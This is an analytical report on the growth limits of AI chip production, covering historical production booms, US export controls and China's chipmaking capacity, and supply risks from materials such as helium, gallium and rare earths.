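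An engineer who develops AI for a chip fab has guessed that the effect would be small at first. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable robots were available too, he expects that leading-edge capacity would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. His estimate seems reasonable because the fabs due to open in that period are already under construction and their owners have ordered the machines, but it is much less useful for predicting the following decade.

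### How earlier production booms compare

Manufacturers have sometimes expanded very quickly when demand jumped. Denain and Rivière compared how much annual production multiplied each year before and after such shocks:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
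| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases considered most comparable to robots, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If the multiple for leading-edge wafer capacity rose by the same factor, it would go from 1.2 to between 1.7 and 2.6. Over four years, capacity would then grow about 8-fold to 50-fold instead of doubling.

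That is probably too optimistic for chips. Much of the wartime boom came from converting car factories to make military vehicles. The equivalent for AI chips is to shift wafer production away from phone and PC chips, and AI companies have already captured some of that capacity. Drone makers began in small workshops, but 3 nm chips can't be made in them.

Synthetic rubber is a closer match, because the United States had to build an industry from almost nothing. Output grew extremely fast from that tiny base, but even with a wartime government paying, building the industry took four years, about as long as building one fab takes now.

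Peacetime growth has been slower but has lasted longer. Davidson and Hadshar note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled in about two years when demand was high. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years. Solar panels are made of silicon, like chips, but they don't need patterns a few nanometres wide, and a panel with a small flaw still produces electricity. Smartphone makers mostly assembled parts that other companies already knew how to make.

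Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a new robot factory in China if money isn't a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. McKinsey gives 28 to 32 months for a fab in East Asia. Fab builders could learn something from Tesla, but unlike a car plant, a fab needs a clean room and hundreds of process steps that all have to work together.

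### What AI and robots do today

Chip designers describe their circuits in code, which makes design the part of chipmaking most like software. AI should therefore speed it up first. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI cut the time to design a new chip from a year to three months, better chips would arrive nine months sooner, but factories would still make the same number of wafers.

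Fabs already use image recognition and language models to find defects and trace their causes. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so outsiders can't tell how much this has helped. The gain in output could be large, since raising the yield of a chip like Rubin from 60% to 90% would increase output by half.

Robots are much further from building fabs. Robot arms can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Manufacturers make around 570,000 ordinary robotic arms a year, but at the recent growth rate that output takes about eight years to double.

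Inside a fab, even capable humanoid robots would add little, because automated systems already move and process the wafers. The people there mainly maintain and repair the machines, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Robots would be more useful for pouring concrete, installing pipes and assembling chipmaking tools, although there is little good evidence of robots doing much of this at fab sites.

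ASML's output will probably be a better early sign than the number of robots. The company is considering increasing its output from about 65 EUV machines in 2026 to about 110 in 2028. If AI helped it make more than 200 in 2028 instead, that would be strong evidence that the obstacles are mostly organisation and skill, which AI can help with, and that fixed physical delays matter less than sceptics think.

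## What have export controls done to China's chip output and to the world's?

The estimates so far treat the chip industry as one supply chain, in which anyone with enough money can order any machine. This has not been true for China since October 2022, when the United States began restricting what China could buy. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. These export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. They cover finished AI chips as well as the tools and parts for making them, and controls on chips have quite different effects from controls on tools and parts.

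Controls on finished chips mainly change which country gets them. Nvidia has more orders than chips, so if it can't sell a chip in China, it sells it to someone else. In one quarter of 2025, sales of the H20, the slowed-down chip for China, fell by $4 billion, and none went to Chinese buyers. Yet Nvidia's revenue from data centre computing fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

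These controls may raise world output slightly while memory is scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s, its best Hopper chip, in 2026. Each H200 carries 141 GB of HBM, so together they would use as much memory as 1.5 million Rubins. If a Rubin is worth 6 H100e, as Dean projected, that memory could support 9 million H100e instead of the H200s' 3 million. The gain depends on memory makers switching the wafers to the newer HBM4.

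Controls on tools, parts and HBM limit how many chips China can make for itself. They reduce the world's output only if nobody else uses what China can't buy.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | Both |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands start licensing exports of some advanced tools | Tools |
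| October 2023 | United States tightens its chip limits to catch versions Nvidia had slowed down for China | Chips |
| December 2024 | United States restricts HBM and more tools | Memory and tools |
| April–July 2025 | United States requires a licence for the H20, then says it will grant licences | Chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow H200 sales | Chips |
| November 2026 | United States restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Chips |
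| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to put three more control bills into the annual defence bill | Both |

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. China can still buy many other tools, and get them repaired. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

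The November 2026 rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also apply to chips already installed. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so for the H100:

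- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is a very small data centre by current standards. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Of the three bills in Congress, the MATCH Act matters most for factories. According to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware, April), the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China and tighten licensing for five named companies, including Huawei, the foundry SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Allies would have 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to adopt matching rules before Washington imposed its own rules on their companies.

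An early version would also have stopped ASML from servicing machines in the restricted fabs. That would have gone further than earlier controls, because China would gradually lose existing capacity without repairs and spare parts. The version agreed in December instead requires US permission for servicing, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The other two bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and require a way to track exported chips. None of the three bills was law as of 4 December.

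### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of its newer dies. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figure for 2026 is 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster:

- Huawei: 0.88 million H100e
- Nvidia: 23 million H100e

Huawei's computing output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the confidence interval. It is about 2–3% of the 36 million H100e that might be sold worldwide in 2026. The estimate of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

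Even this output depends partly on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, and half use no HBM at all. Huawei sells the 950PR for the part of inference that processes the user's input, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed.

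Chinese firms got most of their foreign HBM legally, buying roughly 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect. That same year, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, in breach of US export controls. These purchases made Chinese production in 2025 look stronger than it was, and Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026.

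After that, Huawei's output will depend mostly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

How can the share stay so low while CXMT grows so fast? Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing it gets from each gigabyte:

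- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei catches up a lot with Nvidia on memory but falls further behind on chip speed. Its position is somewhat better for inference, which often depends on memory speed. Huawei's total memory bandwidth rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Its chips may also match Nvidia's in bandwidth per dollar, though this relies on a guess that the 950DT costs $20,000.

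### Smuggling, imports and Horinger

China also imports chips, so the computing power it uses differs from what it produces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made. That would give China about 14% as much as the United States, the same figure Bernstein reached for 2025.

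These figures show where the chips are but not who uses them, a limit that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes in its own data. Companies can rent computing power across borders, a gap that the November 2026 rule is meant to close.

Smuggling adds a lot to China's stock of AI chips, but nobody knows exactly how much. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies also held about 1.16 million H100e that were bought legally or made in China. Smuggled chips were therefore a little over a third of the total on the median estimate, and between 20% and 58% across the full range.

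Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At around $30,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100e. This gap alone can't account for the median estimate, and customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

Smuggled chips come from the same world supply as legal ones, so tighter enforcement would leave China with less computing power and other countries with more, without changing how many chips TSMC makes.

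Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what China can build mainly with its own designs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site's servers need 170 MW and have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. This is only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Horinger uses Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips, and many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. The site needs about 2.1 kW per H100e before cooling, while chips sold worldwide in the year to September 2025 needed about 1.5 kW including cooling. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will use twice as much power but have only 1.7 times as much computing capacity. Electricity probably won't stop such projects, because China can build power plants quickly, but Horinger isn't evidence that plentiful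 power can make up for a shortage of good chips.

### Making chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) multi-patterning. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC could go further with DUV, but it would need more exposures. Epoch AI expects it to stay at the 5–7 nm level until at least the end of the decade.

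SMIC doesn't publish its yields. If defects are spread evenly, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. The same density of defects would give:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Each die in the Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% |
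| Each die in the Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die as large as Blackwell's | 800 mm² | 12% |

This may be why Huawei made the dies smaller in its 2026 chips, even though that limits how fast each chip can be.

A wafer has room for about 137 of the 400 mm² dies. At a 35% yield and Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%, it would produce about 19 Ascend 950s, which together provide roughly 10 H100e of computing power. A TSMC wafer of Nvidia B300s produces about 18 accelerators, which provide 45 H100e. SMIC gets less than a quarter as much computing power from each wafer as TSMC does.

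Even so, SMIC probably isn't the main bottleneck yet. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s planned for 2026 would need about 55,000 wafers, or 4,600 a month, while Chinese chipmakers made roughly 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Memory would run out first even if yields were quite a bit worse than assumed here.

China is also trying to replace the foreign machines. In July 2026, chip stocks fell partly because of a report that a state-owned company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The Financial Times noted that the report rested on a single source. If the report is true, it would weaken the main provision of the MATCH Act, but a new machine can take years to reach the speed and precision of ASML's.

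EUV is much harder to develop. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography only after 2030. If large-scale use came four to seven years after the first working chips, as estimated earlier for other new lithography machines, it would begin between 2032 and 2037.

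Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can fit up to twice as many transistors in the same footprint without finer lithography. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density on a phone chip and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips from 2030.

US export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding such stacks. Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half. But stacking doesn't save wafers, since each chip needs twice as many good dies. It also makes heat harder to remove. Stacking can help Huawei build faster chips, but it adds little to the total computing power that SMIC's wafers provide.

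Huawei also links more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 Ascend 910Cs, five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the extra chips more than make up for each one having a third of a Blackwell's performance. A Chinese AI company can therefore get a powerful system, but China needs many more chips to build it and more electricity to run it.

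### Slowing China or speeding it up?

Supporters of the controls can cite the gaps in memory and chip speed, which both come from things China isn't allowed to buy. They can also cite the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete the training run, and went back to Nvidia.

Critics say the controls give China a reason to build what it used to import. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Dassen has an interest in opposing the act because ASML would lose sales, but the Wall Street Journal also found that Chinese tech executives who used to dismiss local chips as hopelessly far behind now think they can work with Huawei.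 The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model comparable to Google's flagship entirely on Chinese chips.

China's output of AI chips is growing fast, but much of the growth so far has used foreign memory or dies. Absolute output is a better measure of the controls' effect than a popular statistic, the foreign share of China's AI chips. Morgan Stanley found that this share fell from 90% in 2021 to under 60% in 2025, but it would fall when imports were blocked even if Chinese factories made no extra chips.

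Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips rose by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips. The same problem affects this trend, because the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, got its bandwidth from Korean HBM.

Critics have a better case against controls on finished chips than against controls on tools. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers, including AI companies whose feedback can improve Huawei's software. Blocking extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of those customers Huawei can serve. For now, memory seems to limit Huawei's output more than demand does, so allowing or banning sales of Nvidia's H200 wouldn't change that output much in the short run. Over a decade, guaranteed customers could matter more, because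 they make it safer for Chinese companies to invest in fabs and tools.

The next two years should provide better evidence. Using only domestic HBM, Huawei could have made only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, excluding chips with slower memory. If its output stalls in 2027 once the stockpile is gone, the HBM controls are working roughly as intended. If CXMT's production grows faster than expected and Huawei keeps doubling its shipments, that would support the critics, although some of the growth would have happened without controls because China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

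Critics also warn that lost Chinese sales leave toolmakers with less money to expand. China provided 29.1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and should provide about 20% in 2026. So far, ASML has kept raising production anyway, and it can't build enough EUV machines for its customers outside China.

The argument is stronger for immersion DUV machines, because China is a major buyer of them and other chipmakers may not want them all. Zeiss, an ASML supplier, warned that the US measures could disrupt global supply chains, and five EU countries have backed the Netherlands in opposing the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). If demand for AI chips fell, losing a fifth of its revenue would hurt ASML much more than it does now.

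### Do two supply chains make less than one?

Splitting the chip industry wastes effort. Chinese engineers are spending years trying to copy machines that ASML already makes, and SMIC uses far more wafers for the same amount of computing. China can build fabs cheaply and quickly but can't equip them with the best tools.

Yet the controls probably reduce world output only slightly through 2030. ASML and the makers of HBM are sold out, so the machines and memory that China can't buy go to fabs and AI companies elsewhere. Without controls, China would have more AI chips and other countries would have fewer.

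China's separate supply chain also adds capacity that might not exist otherwise, especially in memory. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM wafer capacity by 2030, growing about 30% a year, while growth forecasts for the three big memory makers in 2027 range from 1% to 12%. Entities linked to the Chinese government own roughly half of CXMT, and its competitors worry that it could expand without much concern for profit. A company like that is less likely to limit its expansion for fear of a glut. CXMT mostly makes ordinary DRAM, but that supply could still free other memory makers' wafers for HBM.

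The US government discourages Western companies from buying CXMT's chips. This reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it, because Chinese phone and PC makers can use CXMT's chips and leave more foreign memory for everyone else.

In the long run, a second EUV industry could affect world output more than any of this, because ASML is now the only supplier of EUV machines. If the controls push China to develop its own several years sooner, the two supply chains together might produce more chips in the late 2030s than ASML's customers could have alone. This is speculative, since China might have developed EUV anyway or might still fail.

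### Could China become the larger producer?

Chinese chipmakers aim to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. That would be 17 times the 2025 level, which means output would multiply by about 1.76 each year. TSMC's plans imply that its output of leading-edge wafers will multiply by about 1.2 each year. At 10 H100e per wafer, 500,000 wafers a month would provide the logic for 60 million H100e a year if all of them were used for AI.

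China wouldn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030 in an optimistic case, where China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Other Chinese designers would add to that. Nvidia should be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028, so even if it stopped growing that year, it would make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030. If its output instead grew 2.1-fold a year until 2030, it would make about 29 times as much.

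Suppose that from 2030 both sides' chips improve equally fast, and the two growth rates for wafers continue. China's output would gain on Nvidia's by a factor of 1.76 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.46 each year. The time needed to catch up is:

t = ln(gap) / ln(1.46)

By this estimate, China would take about 5 years to close a sevenfold gap and 9 years to close a 29-fold gap, so it would catch up between 2035 and 2039. But five more years at that pace would take China from 500,000 advanced wafers a month to over 8 million, about 30 times the world's supply of 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. China is very unlikely to achieve that through faster construction alone.

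China has a better chance if it also gets more from each wafer. With EUV and much higher yields, SMIC might close most of the 4.5-fold difference in computing per wafer without building more fabs. One commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, partly because it might master EUV by then. The early 2030s look too soon, because new lithography machines take a long time to spread. China could possibly overtake the United States by the late 2030s if it has EUV machines in mass production by about 2035 and its memory makers keep expanding faster than Korea's.

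## Could withheld minerals, gases or parts stop chip production?

Countries can also use export controls against TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which depend on materials that come mostly from one or two countries. Carl Jackson, who has worked in specialty gases for over 25 years, says in ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* that a typical fab in Taiwan gets nitrogen and other bulk gases from a plant next door. He says it needs another 60 to 70 materials, probably from at least four or five other countries. Running out of just one of them can stop the line, as a missing tool can.

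Losing an input is dangerous when it has few suppliers and no substitute, fabs keep little in stock, and new suppliers take a long time to approve. Approval is slow because tiny impurities can ruin wafers, and a fab that changes suppliers in a hurry risks that damage. In January 2019 TSMC used a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, and the damage cut its expected revenue for the quarter by about $550 million.

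### China's mineral controls

China has the most obvious leverage. It makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. In 2024 it also refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

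| Date | Chinese rule | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| September 2024 | Export licences for antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending all three, and superhard materials, to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
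| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, some covering goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 rules went furthest. Companies outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, a category that includes every current AI chip. The rules also covered refining equipment and five more rare earths, according to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025).

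China suspended these rules in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea. A year later it extended the suspension by only two months, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said that exporters still need the older licences and that China still bans sales to US military users. China has also threatened countermeasures if Washington enforces its November rule on overseas data centres.

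The logic and memory dies in AI chips are made of silicon and need very little gallium, germanium or rare earths. Gallium goes mainly into power and radio chips. Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre and silicon-germanium layers, which 2 nm transistors also need in small amounts. Rare earths matter more for the machines that make the chips. The motors that move wafers inside lithography machines use strong rare-earth magnets, and toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with compounds of yttrium, a rare earth, to protect them from plasma. Losing rare earths would therefore first delay new tools and spare parts, while existing fabs kept running.

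China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States was in force for about eleven months. It caused shortages, and some companies imported the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). No chipmaker is known to have stopped a leading-edge fab. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, which a ban on exports to the United States alone does not cover. The October rules would have been harder to avoid because they applied to every country and to re-exports.

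Replacing Chinese gallium is slow partly because the market is so small. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) estimates that the world produced only about 900 tonnes in 2025, with capacity for 1,700. A refinery in Louisiana plans to produce 50 tonnes a year. Too many such projects could make each other unprofitable. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* quotes the economist Ian Lange as warning, "The market is so small it would crash." China could also cut prices whenever a competitor opened, so private investors will probably want government support.

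### What happened when supplies stopped

Five disruptions since 2019 give a better idea of the danger than market shares do.

| Disruption | Supply affected | Length | Known effect on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese controls on South Korea, 2019 | Over 90% of Korea's photoresist imports, about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports | About a month until the first licences | None |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | Main plants shut from March | None |
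| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | Estimated 70–90% of the purest quartz | About two weeks | None |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 70% of the chips it made in Europe | About a month | Shortages at car plants |
| Gulf helium, 2026 | About a third of the world's helium | Over eight months so far | No known shutdowns |

Chipmakers don't publish every lost wafer, so "none" means only that no significant loss became public.

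Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the type used with EUV. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment to South Korea of EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning wafers) and a plastic used in displays. Japan approved the first photoresist shipment about a month later, and Samsung also bought some through a Japanese joint venture in Belgium.

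Japan's shipments of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to almost nothing in August. Korean suppliers expanded, and within months chipmakers were getting much of their supply from them. Photoresist was harder to replace. When Japan lifted the controls in 2023, Korean chipmakers still bought most of their EUV photoresist from Japanese companies. South Korea got through the dispute partly because Japan kept issuing export licences, so the case is weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do.

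Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines. Two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the chip-grade supply until Russia's invasion stopped them in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but chipmakers had stocks, and suppliers in China and elsewhere made more neon. Chipmakers were also better prepared than in 2014, when Russia's seizure of Crimea caused a price shock. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* notes that the 2022 shortage led South Korea to start producing its own gases. SK hynix expected to use only Korean neon by 2024, about two years after the invasion.

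Makers of silicon wafers melt silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024. The larger quartz producer began restarting after about two weeks, well before the stocks of quartz, crucibles and wafers further along the supply chain ran out. A year-long closure would have strained supply much more.

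Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. The Dutch government took control of it in September 2025, and China then blocked exports from its plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its European-made chips. Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico for lack of parts that cost a few cents each, because carmakers kept small stocks and had to test replacements. China began granting exemptions about a month later, but by then Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese subsidiary, and the dispute continued into 2026. There is no sign that AI chip output fell, though servers also need many simple chips.

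### Helium from the Gulf

The 2026 helium shortage is larger and longer than the others. Fabs use helium to cool the backs of wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry other gases. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, told CBS News that 40–50% of his machines use helium and that the fab would have to shut down without it (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*).

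After the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began in late February, Iranian strikes shut Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, so Qatar could hardly export the helium it had. In October the Associated Press reported that Qatari exports were still severely curtailed (*US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, La Nación).

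Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to USGS figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Jackson puts Ras Laffan at 15% of world capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Qatar's one-third share of output. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reported that repairs would keep 17% of Qatar's capacity for liquefied natural gas, whose production yields helium as a by-product, out of use for three to five years. The rest could return within weeks of the Strait of Hormuz reopening.

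Taiwan was especially exposed. According to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026), it got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Yet in November, a chemistry professor interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plants shutting down. SK hynix said there was almost no chance that the shortage would affect it. TSMC said in March that it expected no notable impact, and its record results in October were consistent with that forecast.

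Chipmakers got through the helium shortage partly because they use only a modest share of the world's supply. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) estimates that share at 10–15%, and CBS News puts it at a fifth. These estimates amount to 19 to 38 million cubic metres a year, while the world without Qatar still produces about 127 million. Fabs can also outbid most other users, such as a University of Chicago laboratory whose supply was cut to half of what it had used the previous year.

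Helium is a small part of a wafer's cost. In Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*, the consultant Danish Faruqui says a 2 nm wafer takes about 240 litres of liquid helium. That can't be right, because a litre of liquid becomes about 750 litres of gas, so roughly a million wafers would use up the world's annual output. If he meant 240 litres of gas, a wafer needs 0.32 litres of liquid. At the highest spot price he gives, $110 a litre, the helium costs about $35 per wafer, while TSMC probably charges around $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer.

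The United States filled part of the gap. By mid-July it was the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). CBS News reports that US exports rose 70%. If that is measured by volume, the increase is about 27 million cubic metres a year, less than half of what Qatar produced. Suppliers also drew on underground stores, which they can't do indefinitely. Russia restricted its helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned exports in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). In a shortage, governments with helium may keep it at home even if they have no dispute with the buyers.

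### Materials for much higher output

By-products are the hardest materials to multiply, because producers base their output on the main product. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and a higher helium price gives a gas company little reason to drill more wells. US helium output has stayed at around 80 million cubic metres a year since 2021.

How much would AI chips need? Patel's figures give about 231,000 logic and memory wafers per gigawatt, and the chips sold in the year to September 2025 come to about 17 GW with servers and cooling. At 240 litres of gas per wafer:

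- 17 × 231,000 ≈ 3.9 million wafers
- 3.9 million × 0.24 cubic metres ≈ 0.9 million cubic metres, or 0.5% of world output

This is rough, but it is enough to compare a tenfold and a thousandfold increase in wafers.

| Input | How supply grows | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and argon | Gas companies separate them from air beside each fab | Easy | Grows with the fabs |
| Silicon | Companies build refineries | 5,000 tonnes in wafers | 500,000 tonnes, less than half of what solar panels use now |
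| Photoresist | Chemical companies build plants | A few years of building and testing | A much larger industry with many more trained chemists |
| Neon | Gas companies add equipment to large air-separation plants | Feasible with investment | Many more such plants |
| Helium | Mostly a by-product of natural gas | 5% of world output | 5 times world output |

Helium looks like the most serious problem if AI chip output grows a thousandfold, but fabs could recycle it or get it from air. USGS's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) reports that closed-loop recycling is becoming more common. If fabs recovered 90% of their helium, they would need about half of today's world output. Extracting the small amount of helium in air is normally far too expensive, but fabs might be able to afford it. Even at 100 times the 2025 base price of $12 per cubic metre, a wafer's helium would cost less than $300.

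Gallium has a firmer limit. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, so perfect extraction would yield 22,500 tonnes of gallium, 25 times current output. That is more than enough for a tenfold increase, but for a thousandfold increase, makers of power chips would need other sources of gallium or have to switch to silicon carbide.

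The quantity of rare earths available shouldn't limit production of lithography machines, but whoever controls the supply could. Even if each EUV machine used a tonne of rare-earth magnets, making 16,000 machines a year would take 16,000 tonnes, under a tenth of current world output.

### How long fabs could hold out

An analyst quoted in Business Today says leading fabs keep two to six weeks of helium, and some important ones up to eight. With good recycling, they could run for six to ten weeks without deliveries. Larger stocks are hard to keep because liquid helium slowly boils away, and shipping containers hold it for only 35 to 40 days, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium*. The United States had a large underground reserve but finished selling it in 2024.

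A partial loss gives fabs more time:

weeks until shortage = weeks of stock ÷ (share of supply lost − share of use saved)

With six weeks of stock, a Korean fab that lost 65% of its helium supply would run out in about 9 weeks, or 15 if it could also cut its use by a quarter. A Taiwanese fab with the same stock that lost 88% would run out in about 7 weeks, or 10 with the same cut.

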